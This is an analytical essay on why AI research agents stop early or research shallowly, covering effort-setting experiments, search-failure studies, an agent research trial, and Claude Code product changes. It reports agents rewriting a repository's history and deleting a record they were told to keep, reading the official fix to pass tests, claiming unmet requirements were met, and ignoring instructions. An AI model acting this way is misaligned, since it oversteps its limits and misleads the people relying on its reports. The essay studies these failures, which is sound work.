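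A test that did count searches gave a different result. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate the supporting documents for the 830 English questions of BrowseComp-Plus. In one version, all the evidence for a question was in a single language, such as French, Japanese or Yoruba, though for 70 questions it stayed in English. They then varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-20B and kept the search tool the same.

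| Effort | Searches, original documents | Accuracy, original documents | Searches, translated documents | Accuracy, translated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.05 | 15.2% | 2.01 | 4.9% |
| Medium | 13.24 | 32.9% | 14.16 | 11.9% |
| High | 26.31 | 36.0% | 28.66 | 15.2% |

On the original documents, the model searched six times as much at medium effort as at low effort and got more than twice as many answers right, so its shallow research at low effort was not a limit of ability. A developer could therefore cause shallow research without changing the model, by shipping a product with a low default effort setting. The next step up in effort doubled the number of searches but raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

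High effort on the translated documents produced 126 correct answers, the same number as low effort on the originals, but used about 14 times as many searches. The high-effort runs also retrieved more of the relevant evidence (33% compared with 18%), so translation made the evidence harder to use as well as harder to find.

To separate failures to find documents from failures to use them, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B all the supporting documents directly. It then answered 90.4% of the questions correctly with the originals and 77.6% with the translations, so most of its failures came from not finding the documents. The search tool was partly responsible because it had to match English queries to text in other languages. But a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 42.3% on the translated documents with the same tool, so a more capable agent could get better results from it. Lu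 and colleagues ran each configuration only once, though the large gaps are unlikely to be noise.

### More checking without better results

An agent may still miss a mistake even if higher effort makes it check more. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings in eight models on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. None of these tasks is web research, but the command-line and software tasks let an agent choose how much to test its own work. The models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort.

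To see how the agents' behaviour changed, the group had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. On command-line tasks that Sonnet 5 itself passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings compared, its verification steps rose from an average of 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On the software repairs, all eight models verified more at high effort, both on tasks they passed at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. These counts leave out every task whose outcome changed, so they can't show how often an extra check turned a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure. They show that agents can do a lot of additional checking on work that was already right, and some on work that stays wrong.

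Two runs suggest why. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest tested setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the task's test rejected it, while the low-effort run passed. In the other, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a code repository. At maximum effort it verified more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. In both runs, the agent's checks missed what the task's test measured.

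Some apparent gains from effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. The software repair tasks came with a project history that contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest setting, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. There were only 44 tasks, and some other models still improved with effort, including Kimi K3, which went from 54.5% to 70.5%.

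Higher effort can also appear to make an agent less able. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran the command-line tasks one effort setting higher, it solved five that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. If each of those 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues repeated some tests four times on a separate benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. A task that an agent solves at low effort and fails at high effort may be one that it solves half the time at either setting.

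The group started each task at the lowest effort setting and retried at the highest only if the result failed an external check. This matched or beat using the highest setting alone for every model and benchmark. But it also gave the model a second attempt at each failed task, which would help even if effort made no difference. A research assistant rarely has a reliable external check, and the models gained no consistent advantage when they had to choose an effort level from the task description.

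### Whether the queries reach the evidence

A research agent can search many times without ever finding the document it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* tested how much of agents' failure this explains by running six open models on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with the same harness and search tool and up to 128 turns. The benchmark labels which documents are sufficient to derive the answer, so the researchers could check after each search whether the agent had found the evidence.

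GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents, got 74.1% right with a median of 14 searches per question, while GPT-OSS-120B, the least accurate, got 38.0% right with a median of 33. Across the agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant evidence they retrieved, but only 0.16 with the amount of text they accumulated. Six agents are too few for these correlations to be strong evidence, so the study also compared agents on the same question.

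On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question and others didn't. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. On questions that some agents got right and others got wrong, the agents that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Controlling for the evidence retrieved removed 56–60% of each stronger agent's advantage over GPT-OSS-120B, so retrieval explains most but not all of the difference between agents.

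These results seem to conflict with the effort experiment, in which GPT-OSS-20B did much better when it searched more. But that experiment varied one model's effort, while the six-agent study compared correct runs with wrong ones. An agent can stop once it finds the answer but keeps looking until then, so long runs tend to be failing runs. Wrong runs in the six-agent study were about two to three times as long as correct ones, but their last new piece of evidence arrived only slightly later. Raising one model's effort from 2 searches to 13 can still help, because 2 searches were too few.

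On one question, two agents ran almost the same number of searches, but only one got the right answer. The clues pointed to Idaho, and the answer was the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about bordering a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained the other clues away. It answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 tested American states one at a time against the clues and reached the right answer after 37. On another question, Kimi ran 90 searches based on guesses without identifying the person it needed, while GLM identified the person in 37. Across all the questions, GLM succeeded where Kimi failed on 109, and the reverse happened on 68.

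The weaker agents may be worse at writing queries, or they may know less that would guide their searches. The shared search tool can't explain the differences between them, and GPT-OSS-120B's results clearly didn't come from searching too little. An agent that half remembers the answer can put it in a query and find the right document immediately, and *LiveBrowseComp* found that GLM 5.1 could answer a fair number of these questions with no search tool. The study acknowledges that it can't separate skill at searching from knowledge that guides the search. A closed-book test on the same questions would help separate them.

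The study recommends that weaker agents abandon a failed hypothesis sooner and stop rewording unsuccessful queries, but it did not test either remedy on them. In its closest test, GPT-4o, a different model, was given the labelled evidence and answered 87.5% correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. Because both the model and the evidence changed, this result doesn't show what the weaker agents could have done with the right documents.

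Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison that kept the model the same. GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.1% with the search tool and 94.7% when it received all the supporting documents, so it could use the evidence but usually couldn't find enough of it. They also tried to improve GPT-OSS-20B's search queries by attaching the reasoning that an agent often writes before it searches. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.1% with slightly fewer searches. The model gained about as much when it went from medium to high effort, but it searched twice as often.

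### Two unpublished papers

In the search tests, a correct answer existed and the agent had to find it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could produce new research. They obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors could judge the agents' results in detail.

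One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different developers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for experiments, and web access.

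The two agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the harness that the experimenters had to fix. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither did.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found its choices of traits, measures and data hard to justify. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

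The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their essay about the trial, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the design and interpretation. But the agents' own AI reviewers, which saw only the finished papers, never accepted either paper and raised many of the same objections.

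### Missing skill or missing effort

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. One of them, poor use of resources, most clearly shows a lack of effort. The personality agent spent just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, though both could check their spending and had instructions to use the credit. The personality agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents declared themselves finished before the original deadline, though in their reports they rated their own papers a weak reject and listed what they would do with more time.

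So the agents had recognised that work remained. When the experimenters added 24 hours, the personality agent used the extra time for a nine-hour test of a new method. The test failed, but the agent could design and run it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't understand how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from human writing and work much faster than people. If this is right, the agents stopped early because they misjudged how much they could do, and better information about their own speed might correct that.

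The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, though it had more than 100 hours left. It used new agents with empty contexts for other jobs but rarely to start again on the problem, so this looks more like a habit than a missing ability. Fulcrum's poetry experiment showed that forced handoffs can help. The trial may have encouraged the behaviour, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure. Nobody forced a restart, so we don't know whether a fresh agent would have found a better idea or rejected the same six again.

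Instruction drift is harder to classify. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them. Only one agent used the paid review it had been given. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this drift to the loss of instructions as the harness condensed the agents' history. The harness bug made the problem worse by forcing 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the other. An agent that no longer has an instruction in its context isn't refusing to follow it, and may still be able to. Repeating the rules shortly before the deadline would show which agents could still comply.

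The agents' response to criticism is better evidence of missing skill. They went through as many as fifteen rounds of revision, so they were not avoiding work. But when a reviewer attacked the basis of a paper, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats. They treated serious objections, such as that the traits were hand-picked, like minor ones. A person who understood which objection was fatal would probably have spent the remaining money on addressing it.

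Even here, adding a caveat is much easier than redesigning an experiment. Greenblatt saw Claude describe fixable problems as limitations, and he reduced the habit by insisting on fixes. The trial didn't include a reviewer that refused to accept caveats. If such a reviewer picked the most serious objection and demanded a new experiment, a good response would show that the agent could solve the problem but hadn't prioritized it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had stuck with their first interpretation.

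The remaining failure was poor judgement about what counts as good research. The agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated weak results as refutations, and moved on to less interesting ideas. They gave up more marketable claims and documented their negative results honestly, so they didn't seem to be trying to look successful, which Greenblatt suspects Claude often does. Their AI reviewers were also too lenient, mostly giving a weak reject to papers that the experts rejected outright. This suggests that the agents lacked a good standard for judging their work, a problem they couldn't fix just by working longer.

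### What happened when an agent spent the money

The agents might have succeeded if they had used their unspent credit. One further run offers some evidence on this, although it was meant to check whether the harness had held the agents back. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, the software obtained a new review of its paper and sent the agent back to work. This time the agent used the full $3,000 in just over two days.

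The paper was still poor. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It did find a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It spent most of its money moving between hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Spending the budget was therefore not enough to produce a good paper, but the agent also managed the budget badly, and one with a spending plan might have done better.

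Earlier pilot runs on both questions used Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. Extra-high reasoning improved the literature reviews and writing, but the same five failures remained. After the pilots, the group also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the harness. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems.

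### What would support a verdict of inability

Before concluding that an agent can't do a piece of research, an experimenter has to vary the elicitation, including the effort setting, and try harnesses that suit the model. A reader of the essay by Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that tracking goals, dividing a budget and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the harness as much as on the model. An experimenter who has seen a model fail in the only harness tried can draw a conclusion only about that model with that harness.

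The agent must also use its budget, and use it on relevant work. Fulcrum's gated agents used nearly all their labels, but they used many of them on prompts they had already tested. An experimenter could require a certain number of new sources or experiments, then check whether they addressed the open question.

Next, the experimenter supplies the relevant evidence to test whether the agent struggles to find evidence or to use it. If the agent now succeeds, the difficulty lies in finding evidence. If it still fails, the difficulty lies at least partly in understanding the evidence or putting it together.

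Finally, the failure has to continue over enough attempts. If an agent fails all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with those failures, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

One failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. Ten failures lower the limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5%. The TabPFN question had three runs, counting the pilot, which no outside expert reviewed. Even if all three had used the same agent, three failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

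GPT-OSS-20B's trouble with translated documents comes closer to meeting the standard. Lu and colleagues tried three effort settings, five search tools and the longer queries, and accuracy never rose above 15.3% in either translated version. At high effort the model made nearly 30 searches per question. When given the evidence, it answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly. This supports the conclusion that the model, with the search tools tried, usually can't find enough evidence in other languages to answer. The case would be stronger with repeated runs, a prompt that told the model to search in the document's language, and a test that combined high effort with the longer queries.

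The trial showed that ample resources were not enough for the two papers, but it did not prove that the agents were incapable. The experimenters have not yet tested what happens when an agent is given what these agents seemed to lack. They could give a new agent the original authors' datasets, or the idea behind their method, and leave the rest of the work to it. If the agent then produced a good paper, its weakness would be in choosing what to study and how. If agents in several harnesses kept failing with that help, even after spending their budgets on the central problem, inability would be the better explanation.

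## Was the habit trained, or set by the product?

If an agent does better research after an experimenter changes its instructions or budget, it was able to check more deeply, but the result doesn't show why it didn't do so by default. Training may have given the model a habit of stopping early, or the product around the model may have set its effort low, included instructions to be brief or deleted its notes. Users can't easily tell these causes apart, because they only see the model through the product. In spring 2026, Claude Code became an unusually well-documented case of product changes affecting how an agent worked.

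### One user's logs

In April 2026, a user complained on GitHub that Claude had become much worse at complex engineering. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, the account belonged to Stella Laurenzo, the director in the headline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits her with an analysis of 6,852 session files. benvanik (2026) posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had written it from the poster's own data. It isn't clear whose logs these were, but they seem to come from one person's work between 30 January and 1 April.

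The analysis counted how many files the agent read per edit and how often it edited a file it hadn't recently read.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits without a recent read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These figures look like a move towards shallower work, since reading a file before changing it is a form of checking, but the baseline is weak. The counts behind the percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last. The ratio was also already falling during the first period, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 5.2 in the week of 9 February. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects, and the new work may have needed less reading per edit.

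The user also built a stop hook that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the agent continue. It fired 173 times in the weeks after 8 March and never before. The hook doesn't measure how often the agent tried to stop before then, because the user added each phrase after seeing the agent use it.

benvanik's text links the decline to a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. The feature hid 58% of reasoning blocks on 8 March, the day a separate report of worse quality appeared, and all of them from 12 March. The analysis also estimated that the reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by late February, before the feature hid any of it.

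Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the link, saying that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" and didn't reduce how much the model reasoned. But he named two other changes that would have affected how deeply it reasoned. One was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. The other was a lower default effort setting in early March.

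### Three changes and their reversals

On 23 April, Anthropic published its own account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A fault made the deletion happen on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
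- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

These dates divide the spring into periods with different settings. The table shows them for an Opus 4.6 user who kept the default effort.

| Dates | Default effort | Earlier reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
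| Before 4 March | High | Kept | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | Kept | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Deleted in sessions that had been idle | No |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Deleted in sessions that had been idle | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | Kept | No |
| 16 to 19 April | High | Kept | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | Kept | No |

Restoring a setting is a good way to identify a cause because it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose an agent reads fewer files when its effort setting drops from high to medium, then reads more again when the setting returns to high. Further training can't explain the change. The recovery also makes a coincidence less likely, because another cause would have had to appear and disappear on the same dates as the setting changes.

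Training may still matter, though. The product selects the medium setting, but a model presumably learns during training how to respond to that setting, and this may have determined how much checking it does.

The evidence is strongest for the length limit. Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt to test their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't describe the evaluation, give a margin of error or report how many others showed no drop. Weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set of evaluations had found no harm. The 3% drop also doesn't show how much the agent checked.

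Anthropic gives no measured effect on users' work for the other two changes. Its tests before the March release found medium effort "slightly lower" in intelligence for most tasks, which is much milder than what the complaints describe. The user's logs end on 1 April, six days before the first reversal, so they can't show whether the reversals helped. A user with logs from the whole spring could compare the ratio of reads to edits for 4 to 25 March with the ratio for 10 to 15 April, when all three settings were back to normal. If the ratio recovered on similar work, that would be good evidence that the effort setting had lowered it.

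### What the product changes leave unexplained

Most of the drop in reading came before any of the three changes. The agent read 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February and 3.2 the following week, both well below the 6.6 of the first period. In the week of 16 March, at medium effort, it read 1.7. The effort setting may have contributed to this later drop but can't have caused the one in February.

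Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better. In another post, bcherny described five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. Anthropic didn't mention this in its April account.

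However, adaptive thinking arrived with Opus 4.6, so a user who upgraded in February got a new model and a new setting together. Their effects can't be separated using the logs alone. Claude Code had an option to turn adaptive thinking off, so running the same tasks on Opus 4.6 with and without it would show how much the setting affects the amount of reading. If turning it off made little difference, the new model's training or the user's changing workload would be a better explanation.

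InfoQ lists other complaints that the account does not resolve. Some users said Claude Code was sending tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. That would make the product seem less capable even if the main model had not changed. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded from Anthropic's account that the fault lay in the harness rather than the models. That is a fair reading of the three changes, but it relies on the company's own investigation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation involving a problem it could fix in days, although its account admits several mistakes.

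### Stopping styles that differ by developer

An experimenter can look for differences that come from the models by running many of them in the same harness, rather than each in its developer's product. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that agents writing software documentation missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with assumptions in 33.1% of 1,267 submissions. But Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex, so a difference between Claude and GPT models could come from either the model or the product.

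In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same seven tools and limits. Each of the 1,011 multiple-choice questions started from one research paper, and the agent had to follow citations to one or two other papers that held the answer. It had at most 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points for tool use, and reading a section of a paper used five points.

The models differed in what they did once they had opened the right papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 codex answered immediately on 47% of the questions that needed one paper and 67% of those that needed two. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 almost always wrote a private note with a "think" tool before answering. The DeepSeek models, Kimi K2.5 and several others usually kept reading.

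When the GPT models failed a question that needed two papers, 34–44% of the failures involved answering too soon. But stopping early didn't make them worse overall. GPT-5.3 codex got 82.5% of all questions right, compared with 77.5% for Opus 4.6, although Opus found the right papers more often. This may be partly because GPT-5.3 codex already suspected some answers from memory and could stop sooner. It got 48.6% right with no tools, while guessing would give about 25%.

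The models also differ in how visible their checking is. GPT-5.4 wrote very little as it worked and put nothing in the think tool. It may have skipped the check or done it in reasoning that isn't in the log.

These styles are consistent with training, but they don't show that training caused them. Park and colleagues reached each model through its provider's own interface, and they say their results measure the models and interfaces together. Models from the same developer can also differ in style. Google's Gemini-3 Pro stopped at a reasonable point and got 89.1% right, while Gemini-3 Flash kept searching, ran out of tokens on 27.7% of questions and got 54.7% right.

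Comparing two releases of Alibaba's Qwen, both with 35 billion parameters, comes closer to showing the effect of training. From version 3.5 to version 3.6, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 38.1%, but the share of two-paper questions on which the agent found both papers fell from 47.2% to 30.2%. The newer version stopped only slightly sooner, after 12.6 turns on average compared with 13.1. Training probably caused the change, but two releases can differ in their data, rewards and much else, so the result doesn't identify which part of training was responsible.

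### Before and after reinforcement learning

Greenblatt suspects that rewards for apparent success taught Claude to stop early. Testing that kind of explanation requires comparing a model from before reinforcement learning with one from after it. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four search agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Their benchmark, SeekBench, labels each step of a run, including whether the agent's search results were clear and sufficient to answer the question.

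They counted a run as overconfident if the agent answered without ever finding clear and sufficient evidence, and as overcautious if it found good evidence but gave no answer.

| Model | Overconfident | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Here "untrained" means only that the model had no extra training for search. In this comparison, reinforcement learning made premature answers less common, the opposite of the suspected effect. Adding a few examples to the prompt achieved more than 40% of the improvement without extra training.

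In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report that the trained agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. They don't explain why this is so much higher than the 35.3%, though the two figures may use different definitions of a premature answer. They also don't give a matching figure for the untrained model, so the 76.5% can't show that training caused the problem.

Part of the fall from 63.1% to 35.3% may come from finding good evidence more often, rather than from a better stopping rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent answers every question but finds good evidence on only 40% of them, so it is overconfident on the other 60%. If training helps it find good evidence on 65%, its overconfidence falls to 35%, even though it still answers every question.

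Training also seemed to change when the agents stopped, since the trained agents were less likely to answer at any given turn, whatever evidence they had. Some of this was a general reluctance to answer. Search-R1 had the lowest overconfidence rate, at 22.6%, but it failed to answer in 18.7% of runs despite having found good evidence. A combined measure of both kinds of error improved only from 0.329 to 0.309.

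The comparison has two other weaknesses. The four agents came from different training projects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one reward. The questions also had short answers that a program could check, whereas Greenblatt's explanation concerns work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning could encourage agents to gather more evidence when a program can check the answer and to stop early when the work is hard to check.

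### Training a model to know when it knows enough

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the stopping decision directly in *CaRT*. Their main test used simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. A separate model asked the questions, and after each reply Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose only whether to continue or stop. When it stopped, another model tried to diagnose the patient from the conversation so far. Because Qwen didn't write the questions, its skill at asking them couldn't affect the result.

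The group built its training data from pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one version, the last answer supplied a crucial fact and the chance of a correct diagnosis rose by at least 50%, so the right choice was to stop. In the other, the last question and answer were less useful and that chance fell below 30%, so the right choice was to continue. Each example included GPT-4o's explanation of the choice.

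In three conversations that the group examined closely, the original model rarely stopped, however much information it had. A version trained on ordinary examples, without the pairs, stopped more often as the conversation grew longer, largely regardless of what the patient had said. Models trained on the pairs tended to stop just after the useful fact appeared. On the full test, the CaRT model led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions.

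The ordinary examples are the most relevant to shallow research. Nobody rewarded that model for being brief or penalised it for being thorough. It seems to have learned that long conversations usually end, and to have used length instead of judging the evidence. A research agent with the same habit would stop at its usual length even on a question that needed more. The examples show that training can create such a habit by accident, but three conversations are too few to show how common it is.

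Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct decision and penalized each wrong one led to longer conversations, so reinforcement learning doesn't always shorten information gathering. The CaRT model's advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training conversations had not focused on.

The training may have taught a skill as well as changing a habit. Liu and colleagues used a hidden-state probe to predict whether a conversation contained enough information. On the test conversations, the probe was right 58.1% of the time with the original model's activations and 77.4% with the CaRT model's. If the difference is real, the original model had little usable information about when to stop, and training supplied it. But the test set had only about 31 conversations, and the 95% confidence intervals (41–74% and 60–89%) overlap widely.

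### A comparison that could identify the cause

A direct test would take a model from before a training stage and the same model from after it, and run both in one harness with the same questions, tools and budget. If the later version searched less, something in that stage reduced its searching. To find out what, the experimenter would train several copies of the earlier model on the same questions and change only the reward. One formula covers the main possibilities:

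$$R = c - \lambda n + \mu v$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of searches, and $v$ is the share of the answer's necessary claims that a grader can trace to a source the agent opened. One copy would have $\lambda = \mu = 0$, so only correctness would matter, a second would have a penalty for searching ($\lambda > 0$), and a third would have a bonus for verified evidence ($\mu > 0$).

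A small penalty per search can make an agent stop searching much earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's chance of a correct answer after $n$ searches is $1 - 0.8^n$. The next search adds $0.2 \times 0.8^n$ to that chance, so the agent should search again only if this gain exceeds the penalty per search, $\lambda$. With a penalty of 0.01, the best policy is to stop after 14 searches, when the agent is right 96% of the time. Raising the penalty to 0.05 reduces this to 7 searches and 79%. The penalty no longer applies after deployment, but a model trained with the larger one may still stop after 7 searches.

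A reward for speed needs its own training run, in which $n$ is the number of minutes instead of searches. Several of the *AgentHop* models called more than one tool at a time, and an agent that learned to do this could finish sooner without checking less.

After training, the experimenter would test every copy on new questions with a generous budget, then repeat the test with a plain instruction to be thorough. If the copy trained with a search penalty searched less by default but caught up with the others when told to be thorough, training would have given it a habit and left its ability intact. If it still lagged behind, training might have reduced its ability too, as seems to have happened in *Budget Internalization*. The experimenter would need several training runs for each reward, because two runs with the same reward can produce different habits.

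Parts of this design have been tried on other tasks. *Budget Internalization* compared models before and after training under a token cap, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of extra practice. *Knowing When to Quit* comes closer to changing only the reward, but removing the penalty for refusing had no effect on its own, probably because the model seldom refused during training. A bonus for verified evidence could fail in the same way if the model almost never searches deeply during training, so the experimenter should start with a model that sometimes does.

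The same test can measure the product's contribution if the experimenter runs the model from before and after training at both high and medium effort. Suppose the earlier version makes 12 searches at high effort and 8 at medium, and the later version makes 7 and 3. Training then removes five searches at either setting, and the lower setting removes four from either version. If the later version instead made only one search at medium effort, training would also have made the model more sensitive to the setting.

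Outside researchers could run this experiment on a small open model. It would show that a particular reward can produce shallow research, but not that the same thing happened to Claude or GPT. For that, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to compare versions of its own models from different stages of training.
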